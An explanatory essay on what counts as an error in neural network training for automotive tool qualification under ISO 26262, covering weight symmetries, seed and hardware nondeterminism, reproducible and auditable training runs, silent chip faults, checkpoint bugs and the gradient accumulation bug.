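# What counts as an error in neural network training when no correct weights are specified

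## Tool qualification and what it means by an error

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software sets the weights by running through examples repeatedly and adjusting them until the network's predictions improve. When a carmaker puts the resulting network into a vehicle, for instance to recognise pedestrians, the training software counts as a development tool, much as a compiler does. Safety standards require confidence that such tools do not introduce errors into the product. Tool qualification is the evidence that a standard demands before anyone may rely on a tool's output.

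The demand for tool qualification makes sense only if somebody can tell a wrong output from a right one. That is possible with most tools, but much less clear with training. The standards define an error as a departure from a correct value, and nobody can specify in advance which weights are correct.

### How training produces weights

The training pipeline is all the software and hardware that turns data, code and settings into trained weights. Its core is a loop that repeats one short procedure, the training step, thousands or millions of times.

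In each step the program draws a batch, a small set of training examples, perhaps 256 road images with a label for each. It runs the images through the network with the weights as they stand and obtains a prediction for each image (the forward pass). A formula compares the predictions with the labels and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. Working backwards through the same calculation, the program computes the gradient: for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimizer, the part of the program that does the updating, then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

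w_new = w − η · g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. Widely used optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of earlier gradients and use them to scale each move.

A network with a single weight w, which predicts w · x for an input x, is small enough to follow by hand. The batch holds two examples, x = 1 with right answer 2 and x = 2 with right answer 4. The weight starts at 1, so the predictions are 1 and 2. The squared differences between predictions and right answers are 1 and 4, and the loss, their average, is 2.5. The gradient of the loss is −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.625. Every further step halves the remaining distance to 2, which is the right weight here because it reproduces both examples exactly. A real network has millions or billions of weights, with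 no known right values for them.

Several other stages surround the loop. During data preparation, people and programs collect, clean and label the examples, convert them to numbers and shuffle them. Large networks need many chips, so the pipeline splits each batch among them, each chip computes a gradient for its share, and the pipeline averages the gradients before the update. If the network is too big for one chip, the pipeline splits the weights as well. It periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data, so that the run can resume after an interruption. Finally, an export program converts the finished weights to the format of the device that will run the network, often with fewer digits per number so that they fit a small chip in a vehicle.

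Things can go wrong at every stage. Shuffling can pair images with the wrong labels, a damaged chip can multiply incorrectly, a resumed run can start without its running averages, and an export program can round badly. Such an error is called silent when the run still finishes without a crash or warning and produces a file of weights of the usual size and format.

### Confidence in a tool under ISO 26262

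ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, "Confidence in the use of software tools", covers tools. The current edition dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on its successor opened on 14 October 2026, and ISO's stated scope for the draft still includes software tools.

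Clause 11 starts from two judgements about each use of a tool. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, explains both. Tool impact (TI) is the possibility that a malfunction of the tool introduces an error into a safety-related product or fails to detect one already there. Engineers record TI1 if they can argue that no such possibility exists, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is their confidence that some measure, inside the tool or later in development, will prevent or catch the wrong output. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low.

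Together the two judgements give a tool confidence level (TCL), by a mapping that Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* sets out:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is misleading, because a high level means the tool needs a lot of extra confidence before anyone relies on it. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

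ZVEI's main example is a program that generates C code from a design model. If nobody tests the generated code systematically, the tool is classified as TCL3 and needs qualification. If engineers verify the code fully with tests, reviews and static analysis, run a dedicated checker over it, or compare it with the output of a second generator, the same tool is classified as TCL1. A checksum has the same effect for a configuration management tool, which might deliver a damaged or outdated file. All of these measures compare the tool's output with a reference. Tests compare the behaviour of the code with what the design model prescribes, and a checksum compares a file with a record of what it should contain. The classification therefore depends on having a reference before qualification begins.

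A training pipeline would almost certainly be rated TI2, since the weights it produces go into the vehicle. Tool error detection is more of a problem. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) reviews the standard's requirements for a lane-detection system and rates errors introduced by machine learning frameworks and training procedures as hard to detect by other means. It concludes that several complex tools may be classified as TCL2 or TCL3.

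At those levels, the tool's user can choose from four qualification methods: increased confidence from use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development in compliance with a safety standard. How strongly ISO recommends each method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which grades the rigour a product needs from A to D, with D the most stringent. According to a table published by the tool vendor TASKING, ISO more strongly recommends confidence from use and evaluation of the development process at ASIL A and B, and at ASIL C for TCL2 tools. It more strongly recommends validation and development to a safety standard at ASIL D, and at ASIL C for TCL3 tools.

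The methods depend on a reference to different degrees. Validation depends on it most, because it means running the tool on test cases and judging the output. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating an existing tool with a test set that covers only a subset of the possible cases, on the ground that the aim is to establish the tool's accuracy and full coverage is unnecessary. A subset may be enough, but somebody has to know the right result for every case in it. Confidence from use needs a record of past malfunctions, which includes only those that somebody noticed, so silent errors make the record look better than it should. Evaluating the development process means examining how the tool's makers write, review and test their code, which does not involve the weights. Development to a safety standard is similar in this respect, although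 the makers will then have to test the tool against their own specification.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* gives an example of such evidence for a framework that manages the machine learning lifecycle. The evidence includes a well-defined development process, deployment on thousands of machines, extensive unit tests and an independently developed test framework for the tool's safety-related features. This evidence is sensible, and none of it concerns any particular set of weights.

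Other standards have similar schemes. In aviation, DO-330 assigns a tool one of several qualification levels according to its intended use and the safety level (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021, *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*). IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based, has three tool classes: T1 for tools whose output cannot affect the executable code, T2 for test and verification tools that may miss a defect but cannot create one, and T3 for tools whose output contributes to the executable code.

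In December 2024 ISO published a separate document on AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which it has already marked for revision. Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools for developing AI models, and has a subclause on principles for training and evaluation. The older scheme in clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 still applies. Tudoor's *Tool Management for Compliance* presents it as a suitable way to qualify such tools under the new document, and Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* describes its principles as directly applicable. Both firms make money from tool qualification, so their view may deserve a slight discount, but the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft supports it by listing ISO 26262-8 among the three parts whose clauses the document tailors or extends. Qualifying a training pipeline for a car therefore still involves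 tool impact, error detection and the four methods.

### How a compiler can be wrong

itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* points out that Clause 11 applies to compilers as well as to test and analysis tools. A compiler, which translates human-readable source code into machine code that a processor runs, makes a good contrast with training because the source program and the language standard determine whether its output is wrong. The standard defines the meaning of every construct in the language. In C, for example, dividing the whole number 7 by the whole number 2 gives 3, because the standard requires the fractional part to be dropped. If the compiled program prints 4 on a sound processor, the compiler has made an error, and we can establish this without asking its makers. Compiler test suites contain thousands of small programs like this one, each with the result that the standard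 requires.

The language standard allows more than one correct output for the same source code. Two good compilers produce different machine code from it, as does one compiler at two optimisation settings, and all the versions are correct as long as the running program behaves as the standard requires. The C standard also leaves the behaviour undefined when the sum of two signed integers is too large for its type, so no compiler output counts as wrong for a program that does this.

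ZVEI describes a code generator's failure as an incorrect translation from model to code. The equivalent failure in neural network training would be an incorrect translation from data to weights, but it is hard to say what would count as one. A source program determines what should happen for every input, whereas a training set gives answers only for its own examples. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, objected to treating a training set as a specification because it is necessarily incomplete and may not even be representative of the inputs the network will meet. They argued that ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely. When they weighted the standard's recommended methods by strength of recommendation, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods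 still applied without a specification. They were writing about the network as a part of the car, but the same difficulty applies to the tool that produces the network.

### Error, fault and failure

The entry *error* (2024) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an error as a discrepancy between a value or condition obtained by calculation, observation or measurement and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. ISO 26262 uses the same wording.

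The second half of the definition lists three kinds of correct value, and a discrepancy with any one of them is enough for an error. A true value comes from the world, as when a thermometer reads 21.3 degrees in a room at 20.9 and is in error by 0.4. A specified value comes from a document, as when an interface description requires a message of eight bytes and the program sends seven. A theoretically correct value comes from mathematics, as when a calculator gets the square root of 2 wrong. Weights do not fit any of the three easily. They do not measure anything, so they have no true value. Developers do not specify them, because if they could, they would not need to train the network. It is less obvious whether theory supplies correct weights, at least outside toy examples.

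Error is easy to confuse with fault and failure. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong line of code or a damaged chip, and a failure is the loss of a required function. In the notes that Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces, a fault can show itself as an error, which can cause a failure. The IEC 61508 definitions that the OPC Foundation reproduces include a note that errors do not necessarily result in a failure.

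In the one-weight network, a fault can produce an error without causing a failure. Suppose a programmer forgets to average, so the program adds the gradients of the two examples. The wrong line is the fault. The gradient is now −10 instead of the −5 given by the formula, and that discrepancy is an error. But the weight moves from 1 to the exact answer, 2, in one step, while the correct program approaches it gradually. There is no failure, and the faulty program does better than the correct one. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same fault does cause a failure. The correct program still settles at 2, but the faulty one jumps to 4, then to −2, and overshoots further with every step.

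A failure can also happen with no fault in the pipeline. According to a further note that Ansys reproduces, an incorrect specification can cause a failure, because the standard defines failure by what a function is required to do, not by what somebody specified. For example, a pipeline may work correctly on a data set with hardly any night scenes and still produce a network that misses pedestrians in the dark. ISO/PAS 8800 treats such hazards as functional insufficiencies, which come from an inadequate specification or limited performance rather than a malfunction, and handles them by extending another standard, ISO 21448. The quality of a network therefore does not prove whether there was an error in training.

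In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, such as a table of expected results, a person who knows the answer, or an independent second program. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, objected that people who wrote about testing usually took the oracle for granted. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if it would take extraordinary effort to find out whether the output is correct. Her examples include programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. Training software belongs in this group, and may be a harder case than most of the others because there may be no correct weights to check against. A program that computes the trillionth decimal digit of π does have a correct answer, fixed by mathematics, and the only difficulty is the effort of checking it.

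### The argument that errors in training are undefined

The problem can now be put as an argument with four premises.

1. An error is a discrepancy between a result and a reference. Where there is no reference, there is no error.
2. Qualifying a tool takes evidence about errors in the tool's output.
3. The output of a training pipeline is a set of weights.
4. Weights have no reference.

If premises 1, 3 and 4 hold, errors in training seem undefined. If premise 2 also holds, it seems nobody can qualify a training pipeline, however carefully its makers built it.

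Few engineers would accept this conclusion, since most could name a bug in training code that they would call an error. So at least one of the four premises is probably false or too crude, and all four are open to question.

Premise 1 comes almost directly from the IEC definition, but that definition covers conditions as well as values. A rule that must hold during every run might count as a specified condition even if nobody can specify the correct value of any weight. Whether satisfying such rules would give a safety assessor enough information is a separate question.

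Premise 2 fits validation well but not the evaluation of a development process. A tool also needs no qualification if someone is sure to catch its wrong outputs later, because it then stays at TCL1. Aviation's practice of verifying the trained model itself is somewhat similar.

One can doubt premise 3 because a pipeline computes many things besides the final weights, such as losses, gradients, averages across chips and checkpoints. The IEC definition applies to any computed value, and the gradient of −10 looked like an error regardless of what happened to the weight. One might also argue that the output that matters is the network's behaviour, and that the weights are only the form in which the pipeline delivers it.

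Premise 4 is the one most people would grant first. It combines the claim that no single set of weights is the correct one with the claim that nothing separates correct sets from incorrect ones. A program has no single correct translation into machine code, but the language standard still separates correct translations from incorrect ones. Whether the same is true of weights depends on whether anything can play the language standard's role in training, and on why there is no single correct set of weights.

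## Why no particular set of weights is the correct one

The one-weight network, whose correct weight is 2, is an unusual counterexample to premise 4, the claim that weights have no reference value. Networks of practical size have no correct values for their weights, even when chance and rounding are ignored.

### Different weights can compute the same function

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve is tanh, which is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Outgoing weights then carry the unit's output to the next layer. A network with one input and two tanh units might compute

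f(x) = 3 · tanh(2x + 1) + 5 · tanh(x − 4)

If the program stored the two units in the opposite order, the file of weights would be different but f would be the same. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the first term also equals −3 · tanh(−2x − 1), so negating a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change f. Two orders and four patterns of signs make eight sets of weights for f. For a layer of n tanh units, the number is n! × 2^n, which for n = 10 is 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200.

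If no unit is redundant, there are no others. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves this for networks with a single layer of tanh units, and *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes an earlier result by Fefferman for deeper tanh networks, under some conditions on the weights. Redundant units make the class infinite. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) characterises the full class for networks with redundant units.

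Reordering units works with any activation curve, but flipping signs needs a curve like tanh, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out. The ReLU curve, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, has a different symmetry. One can double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Any other positive factor works too, so every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalents. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) also describes this symmetry.

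Developers usually draw the starting weights at random from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and the same for every unit in a layer, and the update rule also treats all units alike. Training is then equally likely to produce any of the 3.7 billion arrangements, so an assessor who accepted only one of them would reject almost every correct run.

No sensible assessor would insist on one particular set of weights, any more than on one particular translation of a C program into machine code. The assessor could instead use the whole class of equivalent weights as the reference. For small networks, one could even check whether a set of weights belongs to the class by removing redundant units, fixing the signs by some convention and sorting the units before comparing. The equivalence is slightly imperfect in a computer's rounded arithmetic, because reordering units changes the order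 in which the next layer adds up their outputs. Premise 4 would then be false in the way that matters, because there would be a single correct function even without a single correct set of weights.

This works only if all correct runs end in the same class, and they don't.

### Correct runs end in different functions

At least two things in a training run are random, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both depend on the seed, an arbitrary number that developers choose. Two runs that differ only in their seeds apply the same procedure to the same data, so the choice of seed doesn't make either run faulty.

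Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart such runs end up. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size, and compared the probabilities that differently seeded models gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. At first the models were alike because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between about step 16 and step 256 they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Then, up to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest finished about as far apart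 as they had been before training, and on rare words the divergence ended up greater than at the start.

The loss fell throughout, so all of these models were getting better at predicting text. They approached the same target by different routes and with different mistakes left over. If any one seed's function were the reference for the others, nearly all of them would count as wrong.

Other measurements on language models fit this picture. The averages usually agree well and the details agree less well:

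- With 300 million weights and five runs per condition, *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a standard deviation in the final loss of about 0.008.
- At 1.6 billion weights, three runs that shared the first 90% of training and used different data for the rest scored 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on average over ten benchmarks, while their scores on one benchmark of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.
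- At 3 billion weights, three seeds gave averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but the spread was 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

The figures for 1.6 billion weights come from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), and those for 3 billion from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Agreement is not always this good. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied strongly across eight seeds at 1.3 billion weights, and that much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the further training of an existing model was repeated, scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from having only 1,000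 test questions. There are hardly any such figures for the largest models because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, repeating the training is too expensive.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produced almost as much spread in the loss as varying both, so the two sources of randomness do not simply add up. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did.

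Enlarging the class of equivalent weights to include every function that some correct run might reach would not give us a usable reference. Nobody could list these functions and, more seriously, the definition is circular, because we must already know which runs are correct to know which functions belong. A faulty run can also end inside the enlarged class. In the one-weight network, the program that omitted the averaging step still arrived at exactly 2.

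### Why the same seed is not enough

Even if developers fix the seed, so that every run has the same starting weights and data order, two runs on the same machines can produce different weights because computers round the results of calculations.

A common number format in training is bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits and keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can represent. So

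(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

The exact answer is 258, so 256 is an error if the IEC definition is read literally. But nearly every sum in a training run involves rounding, and a usable definition has to allow for some. Training programs often do long additions in a 32-bit format, where the discrepancies are much smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result.

The order varies because training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. When many parts of a GPU contribute to the same sum, the fastest method is to add each contribution as it arrives, and the order of arrival differs from run to run. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated one gradient calculation ten times on identical inputs. The calculation was part of attention, which a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.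 The largest deviations averaged between 2 and 5 ten-thousandths, and they were exactly zero when the order of addition was fixed.

Even deviations this small grow during training, because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to vastly different final models. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Pham and colleagues found in 2020 that deliberate randomness, such as random layers, could change a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%. Differences in how the software and hardware carried out the calculation could, on their own, change overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%.

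The hardware and software used for training also affect the result. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each on 13 hardware and four software environments, for a total of 780 results, and found that the environment alone produced accuracy ranges of more than 6%.

### Making the rerun the reference

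An engineer may reply that these runs differ only because nobody has specified them fully. If the seed, the software, the machines and the order of every addition are fixed, the run will give the same weights each time, down to the last bit. On this view, the only correct weights for a given run are the ones a rerun produces, and any other set contains an error. This is the best argument against premise 4, because it supplies a reference for every weight and needs no tolerance.

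Engineers can already make training runs repeatable. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does this in production training. The software records or regenerates the random choices so that a rerun makes the same ones. Engineers switch off the feature that tries several routines and picks the fastest, since the pick can change between runs. They make parallel additions run in a set order. They also fix the pattern in which GPUs combine their gradients, which the communication software would otherwise change whenever a network card failed or a connection slowed down.

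All this makes a run repeatable on the same kind of machine. Getting the same bits from different kinds of chip is harder. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, showed that training still diverged between three types of GPU with the same seed, the same software version and every deterministic setting on. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the differences one by one for a language model with 1.6 billion weights:

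- Every chip adds numbers in one prescribed order.
- Some chips can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, where others round twice, so all of them now round twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the other chips do the same.
- A formula computes each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result does not depend on how the chips share the work.

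They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of GPUs, so a single machine can reconstruct a batch that 48 GPUs shared.

How much repeatability slows training depends on which kind one wants. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic version of one widely used attention routine was up to 37.9% slower in the backward pass, though better scheduling recovered part of this. The slowdown for a whole training step is smaller, because making most other operations deterministic adds little time. The two results are hard to reconcile exactly, and probably reflect different routines and workloads. Agreement across different chips slows training far more. On six machines, Donaghy and colleagues' software trained about five times more slowly than ordinary optimised software. On one machine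 it was 6.8 times slower, and 12.2 times slower when both used the same 16-bit format.

This overhead is falling in at least one neighbouring area. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the overhead of deterministic inference, which means running a finished model, fell from about 61.5% to about 34% as engineers improved the routines. The same routines helped make reinforcement learning fully repeatable. In that kind of training, one program generates text with the current weights and another updates them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports large gaps between the probabilities that the two programs compute for the same text, and presents a method that makes those probabilities match bit for bit.

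### How an auditor replays a run

If a training run is repeatable, an outsider can check it. Srivastava and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company cut the training short or secretly added data. An auditor repeats the training on other GPUs and compares the results.

Their method deals with rounding by using more digits than the final weights need. Both parties compute in 64 bits and round to 32 after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally the two 64-bit results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so the company and the auditor would round in different directions. The company therefore logs its rounding decisions whenever this could happen, and the auditor follows them.

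The parties can find where their runs first differ without exchanging all their weights. Each computes a hash of every checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit does. Each then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, forming a tree with a single hash at the top for the whole run. If the top hashes match, the runs do too. Otherwise, the parties go back down the tree, following the branch that contains the earliest mismatch. With 1,024 checkpoints, they can find the first one that differs in ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat only that short stretch of training. The method reproduced training exactly for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, on three types of GPU.

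Donaghy and colleagues extended the idea to a run of 80,957 steps. Repeating the whole run on an ordinary computer would be impractical, so they published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can replay a single step on one machine, and many volunteers together could replay the whole run.

Such an audit establishes that the published weights came from the published recipe, which is what someone checking for tampering needs to know. A safety assessor also needs to know whether the program carried out the recipe correctly.

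### Damaged chips and interrupted runs

Some errors are easy to define once a run is repeatable, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without warning. Zheng and colleagues collected figures from several companies. Meta, training on 16,000 GPUs, had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on average and attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption by GPUs, or about one every eight days. Google reported a case every one to two weeks in its clusters.

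They examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. One GPU's results were off by less than a thousandth. Some GPUs produced errors in every replay of the calculation that had exposed them, while the least frequent errors occurred about once in 100 million replays. Temperature readings, memory checks and the chips' own error counters showed nothing unusual.

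In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two, stayed normal in the next two, then jumped in four of the remaining six, at different steps than in the first two. A bug in the code would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time, so the variation suggested a hardware fault.

ByteDance's detection system, SDCHunter, uses that observation. When something looks wrong, it divides the cluster into two halves that each hold complete copies of the model, and gives both the same data. Healthy halves must produce identical bits. The system compares hashes of the numbers that pass from one stage of the model to the next, which adds less than 4% to the running time. This usually narrows the problem to a group of machines in under 100 steps, and training resumes without that group. The system then replays the suspicious step on the group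 and on healthy machines, comparing layer by layer until it finds the first result that differs and the GPU that produced it.

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues wrote about it. In their comparison, it detected all the confirmed cases, while three offline stress tests detected 20% to 37.5% and monitoring the loss and gradient size detected 25%. This may overstate SDCHunter's detection rate, because the confirmed cases cannot include defects that no method has found. When the researchers planted faults, SDCHunter detected 91% of them.

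Rerunning the computation on a healthy chip shows what the damaged chip should have computed, so nobody needs to know which weights the model ought to have. The comparison works only if the computation is deterministic. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a healthy run from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did.

A training run that resumes from a checkpoint should continue as if it had never stopped, so its state at saving can serve as the reference for its state after loading. *PLUMBLINE* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two states bit for bit as part of a system for validating training at Amazon, and found five silent faults. In one, the optimizer for the model GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its step count. The loss of the resumed run differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other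 by at most 0.02%.

A lost step count can do this much damage because Adam and similar optimizers use it to correct their running averages. The averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the optimizer divides them by a factor that depends on the count and approaches 1 as the count grows. If the count restarts at 1 but the averages keep their values from before the interruption, the optimizer, with the usual settings, multiplies the average gradient by 10 and the average squared gradient by 1,000. Since the update divides the first by the square root of the second, the first step after resuming is only 10/√1000, or about a third, of its proper size. No warning appears, and the weights still move in a reasonable direction.

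Donaghy and colleagues applied the same principle to their own run, which they completed in seven segments. Each new segment repeated some steps of the one before, and they checked that the hashes matched.

### A bug repeats exactly

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that SDCHunter misses errors that occur identically in every copy of a calculation, because it detects errors by comparing the copies. Damaged chips are very unlikely to cause such errors because they fail independently, but a wrong line of code normally causes them because every copy runs the same line.

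The program that omits the averaging step is a small example of this. A rerun computes the same wrong gradient, −10, and arrives at 2 again, matching the first run to the last bit. If "correct" meant "what a rerun gives", the missing average would not count as an error.

Donaghy and colleagues met a real case in their own project, which made every operation repeatable. In an earlier version of their run, the size of the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens of text. They traced this to their reproducible attention routine, which in 8-bit arithmetic returned gradients of exactly zero for the part of the calculation that produces the queries used in attention. Another set of parameters kept growing to compensate. The routine would have returned the same zeros on any supported chip, so an auditor who replayed those steps would have certified them. The developers found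 the bug because the gradient behaved strangely over tens of thousands of steps.

Rerunning the training is also too strict a test. If engineers add GPUs, or replace a routine with a faster one that adds numbers in a different order, the new weights will differ from the old ones even if both versions are equally sound. The choice of which run to repeat is also arbitrary. Donaghy and colleagues used 42 as their seed. If they had used 43, they would have got different weights that were just as reasonable to call correct, and those would have passed the test instead.

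In ZVEI's terms, a rerun is more like the checksum on a configuration file than the second code generator. A checksum can show that a file matches the one somebody recorded, but not that the recorded contents were right. Under ISO 26262, a rerun could therefore support high confidence in detecting damaged chips, faulty restarts and tampering. It gives no grounds for confidence in detecting wrong code, which is the main thing that can go wrong in a software tool. Identifying the gradient of −10 as an error required a formula that the program was supposed to follow, which reruns could not provide.

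## The intended algorithm as the reference

Leaving out the average in the one-weight network was an error because the developers meant the program to average. They needed to know only how each step should compute the next weight from the current one, not what the final weight should be. A specification for training a large network can likewise define the procedure without specifying the resulting weights.

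### One update as a function

A training step starts from the current weights w, the optimizer's state s and a batch of examples B, and produces new weights and a new state:

(w_new, s_new) = U(w, s, B)

The function U is the update rule, which includes settings such as the learning rate. In plain gradient descent the optimizer has no state, and U is the familiar w − η · g. In Adam the state consists of a running average m of the gradient, a running average v of its square, and the step count t. Each step adds 1 to t and then computes

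m_new = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v_new = β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w_new = w − η · [m_new / (1 − β₁^t)] / [√(v_new / (1 − β₂^t)) + ε]

The developers choose β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, and ε, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Everything else follows from w, s and B.

An error is then a step whose output differs from U(w, s, B) by more than rounding could cause. This definition uses the "theoretically correct" part of the IEC wording. Mathematics determines the gradient of a given loss formula at given weights, though not which weights a run should end with.

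Each step is judged against what U would give from the weights the run has reached. Two runs with different seeds pass through different weights, and both are free of errors if every step follows U. A step can be correct after an earlier one went wrong, just as a bookkeeper can add correctly to a wrong subtotal. In the one-weight network, the faulty program's first step is an error because U gives 1.5, even though the program reaches 2, the best possible weight. The definition also covers the faulty attention routine in Donaghy and colleagues' project, which a rerun could not expose.

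Whether a training step contains an error can depend on whether the developers specified only the output of U or its intermediate results too. If the one-weight network used Adam, the missing average would do almost no harm. On the first step, with ε negligible, the update divides g by √(g²), so the weight moves by exactly η whether the gradient is −5 or −10. The new weight would be right even though the gradient was wrong, so the step would contain an error only if the specification covered intermediate results. For a safety assessor, this stricter specification is probably better, because a later change of optimizer could make the same fault harmful.

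On this proposal, the algorithm does for training roughly what the language standard does for a compiler. It allows many different results but still rules out some computations. It separates correct runs from incorrect ones, though both can produce the same weights. Premise 4 may therefore be true of weights taken by themselves without preventing anyone from defining an error. But somebody has to decide exactly what U is, and a bug that affected much of the field for years shows how easily people can wrongly believe they have done so.

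### The gradient accumulation bug

A batch of 32 long texts may not fit into a GPU's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into mini-batches, computes the gradient for one at a time, adds up the gradients and updates the weights only at the end. The *Gradient accumulation* page in Hugging Face's documentation for its Transformers library describes the result as the same update that one larger batch would give.

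For a long time, training with gradient accumulation did not give the same result as training on the full batch. A developer named Zhaofeng discovered in 2021 that it gave a higher loss, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered this in October 2024. Within days, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) published an explanation in *Bugs in LLM Training*, along with a fix for their own training software, Unsloth. They then worked with Hugging Face to fix Transformers.

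The cause was the way the program averaged the loss. A language model's loss is the average over all the tokens it has to predict. With accumulation, the program averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, which is correct only if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

If one text has 10 predicted tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 100 with a mean loss of 1.0, then as one batch they have a total loss of 20 + 100 = 120 over 110 tokens, a mean loss of about 1.09. If each text forms its own mini-batch, the program averages 2.0 and 1.0 and gets 1.5.

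The gradient suffers the same distortion, and the gradient is what moves the weights. In the full batch, every token counts for 1/110 of the total. With accumulation, a token of the short text counts for ½ · 1/10 = 1/20, which is 5.5 times its proper weight, and a token of the long text counts for ½ · 1/100 = 1/200, or 0.55 times. In general, the program multiplies a token's proper weight by

(average number of tokens per mini-batch) / (number of tokens in this token's mini-batch)

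which here is 55/10 or 55/100.

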